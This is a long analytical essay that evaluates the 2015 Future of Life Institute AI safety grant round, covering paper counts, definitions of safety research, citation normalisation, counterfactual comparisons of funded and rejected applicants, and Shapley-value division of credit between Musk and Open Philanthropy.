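Open Philanthropy's later grants give some indication of what it thought. Its grants list shows four more to FLI for general support, worth $550,000 in all. FLI was to use one of them mainly to run another call for technical research proposals, which Open Philanthropy would hardly have supported if it had thought the first call a failure. But these decisions weren't independent of the first one either. Open Philanthropy says Dewey was the investigator for another of the four grants.

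More recent accounts cover the funder's work as a whole. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy's early grants were now old enough to show material signs of impact. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* mentions a short summary of its "biggest wins", which can show that some grants succeeded but not how many failed.

### A checklist for funders' self-assessments

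Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for donations to its AI safety programme, says that because giving depends on rare hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". One example is a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start Timaeus, an organisation that later merged with another and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. One exceptional grant can justify a whole portfolio, but a donor would also need to know how much the programme spent in total and whether Timaeus would have found its first money elsewhere. The later funding shows that Coefficient Giving was impressed, but it is not yet a research result.

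These questions are worth asking about any funder's account of its own grants:

- Who made the judgements, and did the same people choose or run the grants?
- Do the categories add up to the full number of grants? If not, what happened to the rest?
- Did the reviewers read the research itself, or only grantees' reports and counts of papers?
- Did the funder say beforehand what would count as failure?
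- What does it think would have happened without its money, and why?
- Has it counted the time of its staff and of unsuccessful applicants?
- Which statements are against its own interest?
- Has it given enough names and dates for someone else to check its judgements later?

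## Counting papers, citations and acknowledgements

By early 2017, the 2015 round had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It is fairer to calculate the cost per paper using only the money that FLI had paid out, or that the teams had spent, by the date of the count. Dividing the full $7 million by 43 gives a misleading $163,000 per paper, because the money covers up to three years of work and the papers come from only the first eighteen months.

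| Money counted | Amount | Papers counted | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything awarded | $7.0 million | 43 | $163,000 |
| FLI's payments to the end of 2016 | $4.8 million | 43 | $112,000 |
| AI Impacts' estimate of spending to the end of 2016 | $2.5 million | 43 | $58,000 |
| FLI's payments to the end of 2017 | $6.0 million | 76 | $79,000 |

The last row adds the 33 papers that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted for 2017, assuming the two counts don't overlap. The final cost per paper was probably lower, since some teams had money left and papers often appear after a project ends. FLI does not appear to have published a final total.

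The workshop figure is even less useful. According to FLI's 2016 report, the grants funded 15 workshops, and grantees took part in more than 60 workshops and conferences. Academics go to conferences anyway, so 15 is the better measure of what the money bought. Open Philanthropy quoted the 43 papers and 87 workshops only to give a rough idea of how many researchers had been exposed to AI safety.

A more careful count requires deciding which papers are about AI safety, which grants paid for them, how to divide credit among funders, and how to compare citations across years and subjects. Each decision can change the result a lot.

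### Which papers are about AI safety

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* draws the boundary by motive. It includes a paper only if concern about transformative AI motivated it and it contributed something substantial. (Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did.) It excludes papers that their authors would probably have written without that concern. This rule should remove relabelled research, but applying it requires guessing why people wrote their papers.

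The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University selects research by subject instead. It counts research on getting AI systems to perform their intended functions in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. The count includes work on robustness, explainability and bias, whatever the researchers' motives, but little work on public policy and no research agendas.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) defined the subject more narrowly, drawing largely on the safety policies of leading AI companies. The definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Silva put work on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers, for example, in a separate reliability class.

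Some of the round's papers would pass one test and fail another. Owain Evans and his colleagues' paper on learning the preferences of inconsistent people would probably pass all three. Brian Ziebart's team published a method for making predictions when the training data are a biased sample, which fits ETO's definition but probably neither of the others. Nick Bostrom's report on openness in AI development would probably pass the other two tests but not ETO's, because Riedel and Deibel's rules cover strategy and Silva's safety class includes governance, while ETO's definition leaves out such indirect effects.

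Most recent counts rely on software because there are tens of thousands of papers to sort. Keywords alone don't work well, because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to check the matches. Silva used one language model to screen every title and abstract and a second to check the candidates more closely, which removed the 31% of safety candidates in which safety was a side issue.

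Silva also tested the screening by running a model from another company on a sample of papers. The two made the same decision on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, after weighting the sample to match the whole collection. One author then judged 30 papers on which they disagreed and sided with the other model on 18, all of which Silva's screen had wrongly kept. The second stage was meant to catch such errors.

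### Linking papers to grants

Researchers usually thank their funders in a paper's acknowledgements. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used these acknowledgements to trace funding for 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. They found a funder for 61% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 and treated their funding data as a lower bound. They sorted through 78,333 funder names, many of them different names for the same organisation.

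Authors funded in the 2015 round might thank FLI, Elon Musk or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which held the money. Open Philanthropy's money reached the teams through FLI, so searching acknowledgements for Open Philanthropy's name would probably miss the marginal projects it made possible.

An evaluator could instead use FLI's own list, which names a grant holder for each paper. It probably overcounts, because grantees had an incentive to report as much as they could, and it includes working papers, workshop papers and technical reports as well as peer-reviewed work. The evaluator should therefore publish two totals: a lower one with only the papers that acknowledge the grant, and a higher one that adds the rest of FLI's list.

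### Sharing the credit

Many papers have several funders, and if each one claims the whole paper, the same work counts several times. To avoid this, Riedel and Deibel gave *fractional credit*. If three organisations supported a paper with 30 citations, each gets a third of a paper and ten citations. In their database, support means either employing an author or paying for the work.

If a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and another at DeepMind write a paper together and thank FLI for a small grant, FLI gets a third of the credit, even if it paid for only one month of one person's time. Riedel and Deibel knew that equal shares were unrealistic, but finding the true shares would have taken too much work.

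Even with better information about who paid what, fractional credit wouldn't measure additionality. Suppose three funders each give $50,000 to a project that needs all $150,000. The paper wouldn't exist if any one of them had declined, so each grant made the whole difference. But if a fourth funder had been ready to replace any one of them, no single grant would have made a difference. Fractional credit gives each funder a third in both cases. It stops an evaluator from counting the same paper three times, but it can't show what would have happened without a given grant.

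### Comparing citations fairly

An older paper has had more time to collect citations, and a paper on a popular subject has more potential readers. The usual correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same year and subject. Suppose a machine learning paper from the round has 60 citations and similar papers average 40, while a law article has 12 and similar articles average 6. Their scores are 1.5 and 2.0, so the law article did better relative to its field.

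Riedel and Deibel dated published articles by their publication and unpublished ones by their first appearance online. *Cheating Death in Damascus* was available by 2017 but wasn't formally published until 2020, so it looked like a new paper that had attracted citations remarkably fast. It would be fairer to date every paper from its first appearance and count the citations from its first five years.

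Citation counts also vary by subject. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. But a larger share of safety articles have American authors, whose work tends to attract more citations. Among American articles in ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, those on safety average 48 citations, against 34 for AI articles overall, an advantage of about 40%. Among British articles, the advantage is only about 10%.

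Citations are also uneven, which an average doesn't show. ETO counts an article as top-cited if it is in the most-cited 10% for its year. About 14% of American safety articles are top-cited, and they receive about 68% of the group's citations. One famous paper could raise the average enough to make a mediocre set of grants look excellent, so the median is a useful check.

Even after a perfect correction, citation counts don't show whether researchers used a paper's results. Riedel and Deibel called citations at best a measure of how much people discuss a paper, and they noticed that papers on the edge of AI safety, such as those on self-driving cars, could dominate their rankings because they had a wider audience. The knowledge test for the 2015 round requires use by researchers outside the funded teams. An evaluator would have to remove the grantees' own citations, then read the remaining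 citing papers to separate those that use a result from those that only mention it in a list.

### Choosing a comparison group

FLI's papers should be compared with other funded papers from the same conferences and years, rather than only with the average paper. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 4% of papers with public or nonprofit funding from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no recorded funder and 12% of papers with industry funding. Funders choose teams they expect to do well, so the money may explain little of the gap.

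That comparison tests quality. To test whether the grants produced more safety research, an evaluator could match each grantee with researchers who had a similar subject, seniority and publication record in 2014, and compare how the two groups' output changed. Suppose the grantees went from one safety paper a year to nine, while an equally large comparison group went from one to four. The grantees' output rose by eight and the comparison group's by three, so the estimated effect is five papers a year.

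The figure of five could be too high, because people who apply for safety grants already plan to work on safety. It could also be too low, because the competition may have interested some rejected applicants in safety, and those applicants might be in the comparison group.

### A fall that nobody could explain

Riedel and Deibel published their database in December 2020. It aimed to cover nearly all the papers, books and reports that 17 organisations with an interest in safety had produced since 2016, about 360 works. FLI was one of the 17, along with OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The database also included about 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers and work from other organisations, but its coverage of these was much less complete.

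They separated technical research from what they called *meta safety*, which includes forecasting, governance and strategy. Technical research appeared to shrink in the final year.

| Technical safety work | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| Papers and blog posts | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel found no convincing explanation for the fall. The pandemic might have been responsible, since most of the fall was in conference papers, but meta safety conference papers increased over the same period. Organisations may not yet have known about their staff's latest papers, though that should have affected both kinds of research. MIRI kept most of its work private by then, but the fall was visible at the largest contributors too, including OpenAI and DeepMind. The unexplained fall lowered Riedel and Deibel's confidence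 in the data so much that they didn't compare how individual organisations' output changed over time.

Their caution was sensible, because the 2015 projects were mostly over by then and an evaluator in 2021 could easily have concluded that the field was shrinking as the early money ran out. The second row suggests otherwise, since subtracting the 17 organisations' papers leaves 19 from everyone else in 2019 and 32 in 2020. Coverage of those papers was incomplete, but the rise fits what happened next.

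### Safety's share of conference papers

In 2026 a team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. The model labelled each paper as safety, reliability, ethics or general AI research based on its title and abstract.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
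| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share grew about 25-fold. Silva's November 2026 study of ten conferences found a similar pattern, with safety's share rising from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both counts show the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024. They use similar definitions and models from the same company, so they could share some errors, but together they are strong evidence that safety research has grown much faster than machine learning as a whole.

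The team that did the three-conference count also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a fixed list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and FLI in eight.

Those eight papers don't measure the output of the 2015 round, because work from the round had mostly appeared before 2019 and some of the eight may come from FLI's later grants. Open Philanthropy also spent far more, so the gap between 120 and eight doesn't show that it chose better projects. The search covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, and the team estimated that it missed about a tenth of the affiliations.

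### How the boundary changes the answer

Other counts of what sounds like the same field differ widely. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) started with 2,783 papers from databases and reference lists and included 383 after the authors read them. Each paper had to state a concern with safe AI and have results that applied beyond one narrow use. ETO used software and a broad definition, and found more than a hundred times as many papers as the 383 included there.

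| Count | Years | Safety papers | Share of the papers searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | 2016–2020 | about 360 | not applicable |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | up to 2023 | 383 | not applicable |
| Three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva, ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller, twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| ETO, all English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |

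How important the 2015 round looks depends on which papers count as AI safety research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* puts the total for 2017 to 2022 at about 30,000 articles, or 5,000 a year. The round's 33 papers from 2017 would be less than 1% of a typical year's output. A narrower count of 360 works, by Riedel and Deibel, comes to about 72 a year, and 33 papers would be nearly half of that. Some of the 33 would fail Riedel and Deibel's test of motive, but FLI may still have paid for much of the field as they define it.

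Measured growth also depends on which papers are counted. ETO found that safety research roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023, from a much smaller base.

Two studies can also report similar totals while counting different papers. Roytburg and Miller's figure was 2.8% and Silva's was 3.1%, but Silva matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and only 27% of those belonged in Silva's own safety class. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where the figure was 81%. A funder could therefore quote an accurate growth rate for "AI safety" that mostly describes research it never meant to support.

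An evaluator should choose the definition that matches the claim and then repeat the count with another. For the 2015 round, a narrow definition fits best because FLI wanted to pay for work that ordinary funders would neglect. If the round looks good only under the broad definition, its papers probably resembled research that was already common.

### What the counts leave out

The conference data miss the most important years. Most of the 2015 projects should have ended by August 2018, but the three-conference count starts in 2019 and Silva's in 2020. Neither count can show whether safety papers became more common after the grants began. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review does cover the period and shows growth from 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning.

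Filling this gap would take fairly little work. The three-conference team published its instructions to the language model, and another researcher could run them on papers from 2012 to 2018. The first three or four years would show the trend before the grants, and acknowledgements in the later papers would show how many of them FLI funded.

A count of papers would still miss much of what the round funded. Policy and forecasting received 27% of the listed money, but those subjects account for only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences. The four education and outreach grants were not mainly for producing papers. AI Impacts publishes most of its research on its own website, so Riedel and Deibel included only its featured articles. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out online forums, though they acknowledged that some safety researchers have much of their discussion there.

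Paper counts can also understate work on newer subjects. Silva found only 28 conference papers on four topics close to the field's central worries: keeping control of untrustworthy systems, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks. Researchers at companies and nonprofits often publish such work as reports or blog posts, so a low count doesn't mean nobody is doing it.

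Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people have joined the field. The safety and ethics papers that Roytburg and Miller studied had 20,690 authors, but only 22% of them wrote more than one of those papers in six years. Some of the others were new to the field, and some may have published elsewhere, but counting every author as a new safety researcher would still greatly exaggerate the growth. It also wouldn't fit the people test for the 2015 round, which depends on years of work.

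Finally, a minor extension of a known method and a result that redirects the field each count as one paper. If a few papers account for most of the value of research, the total is little help in judging whether a portfolio contained anything important.

### Growth from outsiders

The fastest growth has come from researchers with no visible link to the organisations that first built the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences (56%) had a link to an organisation or funder on the team's list, which includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. One paper more or less would have moved the 2019 share by 11 percentage points, but the later numbers are large enough to show that researchers without such a link now write most of the papers.

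The falling share of papers linked to a listed organisation could mean that the early funders succeeded, since field-building is supposed to make a subject respectable enough for people to work on it without special grants. The original community also grew thirtyfold by this count, from five linked papers to 150.

Or the early funders may not have been needed. The sharpest rise came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, more than four years after the 2015 round ended. Millions of people began using systems that could give dangerous advice or ignore their instructions, which gave researchers an obvious reason to study safety. Researchers also had models to test and companies eager for answers.

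The subjects of the new papers also suggest that the technology drove the boom. Interpretability, *red-teaming* (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers, and much of this work depends on modern neural networks. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal decision-makers that MIRI pursued with its grant from the round, fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers hardly changed, at around six to eight a year. If the early grants had driven the boom, the subjects they paid for should have grown more.

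There is some evidence on the other side. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The numbers were tiny, and the companies were expanding their own safety teams at the time, but the subject was already growing somewhat before the public noticed it.

The data also make outsiders look more independent than they are, because the search covered only the organisations named in each paper. Suppose a professor took up AI safety in 2015 because of an FLI grant and now funds the work with National Science Foundation money. The professor's latest paper would count as an outsider's, as would papers by former students who have moved to other universities. Successful field-building would produce papers like these, but none of them would be credited to the early funders in the count.

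The boom probably explains most of the papers since 2023, but the early funders could still have made a difference by preparing some of the people and ideas it drew on. An evaluator could pick a hundred outsider papers at random and trace where their authors first came across AI safety, who taught them, and whose methods they used. If a fifth of the papers led back to people or results from the early grants, the growth from outsiders would be partly the funders' achievement. If almost none did, that would be strong evidence that the field would have grown without the early grants.

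## Estimating what would have happened without the money

Even a careful count of papers includes work that researchers would have done without the grant. To find out how much a grant added, an evaluator needs to know how similar researchers fared without one. Economists and sociologists usually find these researchers among the applicants that a funder turned down. Large health and science agencies keep records of thousands of rejected applicants, so most of the evidence comes from medicine. But the methods apply to any competition that ranks its applicants.

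### Applicants just above and below the line

Suppose a panel scores 200 proposals and has money for 50. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would confuse the effect of the money with the effect of the winners' talent. But the teams ranked 50th and 51st are probably about equally good, and a slightly different panel might have swapped them. A *regression discontinuity design* therefore compares teams just above the funding line with teams just below it. If the two groups' later records differ sharply, the money is the likely cause, provided that nobody moved the line or changed a score to let a particular team in.

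Many funders don't follow the scores strictly, so the estimate needs a correction. Suppose 80% of teams just above the line and 20% of those just below get a grant, and the teams above publish an average of three more papers than those below. Being above the line raises the chance of a grant by only 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 3 ÷ 0.6, or five papers.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) studied applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, according to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026). Perhaps many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere and carried on. FLI's round looks far cheaper, at $58,000 to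 $163,000 per paper, but those figures count every paper the grantees reported, including any they would have written without the grant.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used the same design on early-career grants of €250,000 in the Netherlands, where the national research council follows its rankings strictly. They compared applicants ranked one or two places above the funding line with those one or two places below it.

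| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had raised about €180,000 more than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Yet papers and citations showed no jump at the funding cutoff. Sociologists call this the *Matthew effect*, in which success brings more success even without better work. Part of the reason is that some losers stopped applying. But among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, the earlier winners succeeded 44% of the time and the earlier losers 25%. Bol and colleagues couldn't tell whether the first grant impressed reviewers or gave the winners time to write better proposals.

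The Dutch results suggest that a first grant makes a second more likely even when the research is no better. The second FLI grants that Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans won in 2018 may reflect excellent research, but this effect makes them weaker evidence that the 2015 round advanced the field.

### Whether rejection makes researchers better

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) found that junior scientists who narrowly missed a standard NIH research grant later did better work, as measured by citations, than those who narrowly won one. The scientists had applied between 1990 and 2005, for grants that averaged $1.3 million over five years. In the first five years after the decision, 16.1% of the narrow losers' papers were among the 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

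These figures cover only scientists who stayed in the NIH system, and losing drove some scientists out. The team estimated that one near miss had a 12.6% chance of making a scientist disappear from the system permanently. If the weaker losers were more likely to leave, the remaining losers would look better even if rejection had improved nobody. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing winners with few hits until both groups had shrunk equally, and the losers still did better.

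Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers, and half of each group are strong researchers and half are weak. Strong researchers' papers are hits 20% of the time, and weak researchers' papers 10% of the time. If 40 strong and 40 weak winners stay, 15% of their papers are hits. If 40 strong and 20 weak losers stay, almost 17% of theirs are. The losers' rate is higher only because more of their weak researchers left, but this selection can make it seem that they learned from failure.

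Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. They again found that rejected researchers who later reapplied had more highly cited work. But when they included everyone near the funding line, whether or not they reapplied, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the apparent benefit of failure was probably due to who chose to reapply. One reviewer of the version published as *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* thought that even the result for those who reapplied seemed to be due to a single funder, Austria's.

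The Matthew effect held up better, though it was much smaller than a simple comparison suggests. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant won a later grant, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the overall gap came from differences between the applicants rather than from the money. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, a summary from the Research on Research Institute, attributes the remaining effect mainly to earlier winners applying more often, not to reviewers favouring them.

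Discouragement matters in a field as small as AI safety was in 2015. About 38 teams reached FLI's second stage but did not get a grant. If losing affected them as it did the NIH applicants, about five would have given up because of it. This estimate is rough, because leaving a funding system is different from leaving a subject, but evaluators should subtract such losses from the round's benefits.

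### Competitions without a strict line

Some panels weigh scores against other considerations, so no clear cutoff separates winners from losers. An evaluator can instead use *propensity score weighting*, which estimates each applicant's chance of winning from recorded characteristics, such as age, institution and earlier grants, and then gives more weight to the losers who most resemble winners.

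Stavropoulou and Viney used it on early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016, which had 814 finalists and 408 winners. Winning had no detectable effect on papers or citations in the group as a whole, but it greatly increased later research income. Among women, but not men, winners' papers were more highly cited than those of comparable losers.

The method can balance applicants only on what the funder recorded. If the panel funded one applicant because it noticed a better idea, and the data don't show this, the evaluator will mistake the idea's success for an effect of the money.

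Stavropoulou and Viney also left out 45 of the 451 unsuccessful finalists (10%) who had won an award from another funder. The true share could be higher, since the data didn't cover every other source of money. Leaving these people out gives a cleaner comparison between having an award and having none. But a funder that wants to know what difference its own money makes should keep them in, because they show what happens when it rejects applicants.

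### The cost of changing a scientist's subject

These studies measure how much researchers publish and how often others cite them. FLI cared more about what researchers worked on, because it wanted them to take up questions that nobody else would fund. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what it costs to get scientists to change subjects by studying NIH's targeted calls, which offer money for research on a specified topic. He compared each call with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied.

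Scientists mostly applied for work close to what they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) estimates that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. More money attracted more applicants, but its effect was much weaker than that of similarity.

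An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is not a large change. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) gives the example of a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same methods and laboratory animal. It adds that many scientists returned to their main interests when the money ended.

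Many projects in the 2015 round received about $60,000 a year. That is a seventeenth of Myers's $1 million, but medical laboratories cost far more than theoretical computer science, so his ratio, a fourfold increase, may be a better guide. For a computer scientist whose ordinary grants came to $100,000 a year, a fourfold increase would mean an extra $300,000, still five times what FLI typically paid. On these figures, the grants were too small to persuade an established professor to move to a new subject. They would mainly have gone to people who already worked on safety, or whose existing research could be presented as safety work, which fits Open Philanthropy's later worry about relabelled research.

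There are reasons to expect a better result from the first AI safety grants. Some applicants had probably read about AI risk and wanted to work on it before any money was available, so a small grant could have been enough. Students have less invested in a subject than professors do, so it should be cheaper to get them to switch. Myers also found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost. An evaluator should therefore look mainly at students and junior researchers for the round's effect on people.

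### Too few finalists

Comparing teams just above and just below the funding cutoff would be the most convincing test of the 2015 round, but there were too few of them. By Tegmark's figures, about 75 finalists competed for the 37 awards. An evaluator might treat the ten teams on each side of the cutoff as equally good, which would leave only 20 to compare.

The smallest effect that a comparison of two groups can reliably detect is about 2.8 × √(1/a + 1/b) standard deviations, where a and b are the group sizes. This assumes the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For very small groups, the multiplier is slightly larger than 2.8.

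| Comparison | Winners | Losers | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI finalists near the line | 10 | 10 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| All FLI finalists | 37 | about 38 | 0.7 |
| Medical Research Council finalists | 408 | 406 | 0.2 |

A difference of 1.3 standard deviations is very large. If three of the ten narrow losers were working on AI safety five years later, at least nine of the ten narrow winners would have to be doing so for a standard test to find a statistically significant difference. Detecting even the large Dutch effect, a rise from 10% to 26%, would require about 90 people on each side. Using all 75 finalists would enlarge the sample but bring back the original problem that the winners were probably better to begin with.

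An evaluator could get bigger groups from FLI's first stage by comparing the 30 best teams that FLI turned away with the 30 weakest that it invited to continue. But only about half of the finalists won grants, so the evaluator would have to divide any difference between the groups by about 0.5 to estimate the effect of a grant. The smallest detectable effect would then be about 1.4 standard deviations, slightly larger than before.

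Open Philanthropy also chose the funding line after seeing the proposals. It set its contribution at the amount needed to fund all those the panel thought strongest, which probably put the line where quality dropped. The teams on either side may therefore have been less alike than those in a competition with a fixed budget.

The rejected proposals are not public, but this is the easiest obstacle to remove. The funders that worked with Traag and colleagues matched their own applicants to publication records and shared only averages and totals. FLI could do the same without naming anyone. The result would probably be inconclusive, but even a table showing how many funded and rejected applicants worked on AI safety in 2020 would be better evidence than anyone has now. A funder planning a new competition could get still better evidence by drawing lots among proposals near the funding cutoff,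 which RoRI calls partial randomisation.

Comparing winners with losing applicants can estimate what a single award did for its recipient, but not what the whole round did for the field, however large the groups. Competing for a grant may have drawn some of the losing applicants towards AI safety and put others off. Neither would have happened without the round, so the comparison can't show what the field would have looked like without the money.

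### The eight marginal projects

The closest thing to a comparison group in the public record is the about eight projects that were below the funding line before Open Philanthropy contributed. After reading their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

Six of the eight marginal projects went well, but we can't tell from this whether the marginal projects were worse than the rest, because Open Philanthropy didn't publish the same figure for the other 29. That figure wouldn't have helped much, because even if 28 of the 29 had gone well, a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

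Research on medicine gives some reason to think that marginal grants can be nearly as useful as others. In 2025 Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy and two colleagues asked which NIH grants would have disappeared between 1980 and 2007 if the budget had been 40% smaller. They used reviewers' scores to identify the grants that would have been cut first, then searched for links to drugs approved since 2000. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, the patents for 40 of these drugs had a direct link to an NIH grant, and 14 of the 40 were linked to a grant that would have been cut. That is 35%, not far below those grants' 40% share of the budget. If reviewers had been very good at spotting future medicines, that share of drugs would have been much lower.

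The team also looked for drugs whose patents cite papers from NIH grants. Just over half of the 557 drugs (51.4%) cite at least one paper from an at-risk grant. But a patent can cite a paper that its inventors could have done without. When the team counted only drugs for which at least a quarter of the citations went to at-risk research, the share fell to 11.7%. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, adds that they found no evidence that the at-risk grants linked to drugs were worse than the others. (The abstract puts this slightly differently, but both versions suggest that a low score did not mean a poor project.)

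An evaluator could use the same method on the eight projects if Open Philanthropy named them. For now, an evaluator can only roughly estimate the effect of Open Philanthropy's money, by multiplying the number of projects by the chance that FLI would otherwise have turned them down, the chance that nobody else would have funded them, and the share that went fairly well.

| Estimate | FLI would have said no | Nobody else would have paid | Went fairly well | Additional good projects | Cost of each |
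|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | $790,000 |
| Middle | 75% | 70% | 75% | 3.2 | $380,000 |
| High | 95% | 90% | 75% | 5.1 | $230,000 |

The first two percentages in each row are assumptions. Open Philanthropy was confident early on that FLI would have said no, and it thought most of the round's projects might not have found money elsewhere. Those views support an estimate between the middle and high ones. Open Philanthropy's later doubts favour the middle estimate.

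### The proposals that Dario Amodei rescued

Open Philanthropy also changed which proposals got through the first stage. Its adviser, Dario Amodei, argued for 11, and FLI advanced ten of them. Open Philanthropy believed those ten would otherwise have been rejected at that stage. The panel funded four and rejected four, and the other two either were rejected or withdrew.

Four of the ten rescued proposals won grants (40%), compared with 33 of the other finalists, who numbered about 65 (roughly 51%). The gap means little with so few proposals. If the first-stage reviewers had ranked the proposals accurately, hardly any of the rescued ones should have won. The first stage therefore seems to have discarded some proposals about as good as those it kept, and there may have been others among the 225 or so that FLI turned away. Amodei's seat on the panel weakens this evidence, and so does the fact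 that he presumably chose the best of the discarded proposals.

Open Philanthropy largely credited its own involvement for these four grants, but it didn't say whether they were among the eight marginal projects. If they were, eight projects were funded because of its money and advice. If they weren't, the total is 12, but the four additional projects received money from Musk that would otherwise have gone to other teams. Those four didn't increase the number of funded projects, so the only gain from them was any difference in quality between them and the four they replaced.

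### Dividing the credit

When each funder takes credit for every project that would not have happened without its money, the credits can add up to more projects than were funded. Suppose that Musk's money alone would have funded 29 projects, Open Philanthropy's alone would have funded none, and both together funded 37. Musk's counterfactual credit is 37, because no projects would have happened without his money, and Open Philanthropy's is eight, because 29 would have happened anyway. The two credits add up to 45, although only 37 projects were funded.

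The *Shapley value* divides credit among the funders so that their shares add up to the total. Each funder's share is the average number of projects it adds, taken over every order in which the funders could have joined. If Musk joins first, he adds 29 projects and Open Philanthropy then adds eight. If Open Philanthropy joins first, it adds none and Musk then adds all 37. Musk's share is therefore (29 + 37) ÷ 2 = 33, and Open Philanthropy's is (8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4.

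| Funder | Amount | Counterfactual credit | Cost per project | Shapley value | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $6,000,000 | 37 | $162,000 | 33 | $182,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,186,000 | 8 | $148,000 | 4 | $297,000 |
| Total | $7,186,000 | 45 | | 37 | |

Which funder got better value depends on the method. By counterfactual credit, Open Philanthropy got slightly better value than Musk, but by Shapley value it paid over 60% more per project.

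Both results assume that every project was worth the same, so that a $20,000 study counts as much as a $1.5 million centre. They also assume that FLI would have turned down all eight marginal projects. If it had trimmed other budgets and kept four of them, Open Philanthropy's counterfactual credit would fall to four and its Shapley value to two. Finally, they assume that Open Philanthropy would have funded nothing without Musk. If it would instead have run its own competition and funded eight projects, both methods would credit Musk with 29 projects and Open Philanthropy with eight.

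The Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant. FLI organised the competition, and neither donor could have funded these projects without it. With FLI as a third participant, the values become about 17.2 each for FLI and Musk and 2.7 for Open Philanthropy. Adding the reviewers or the universities would shrink these shares again, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding participants.

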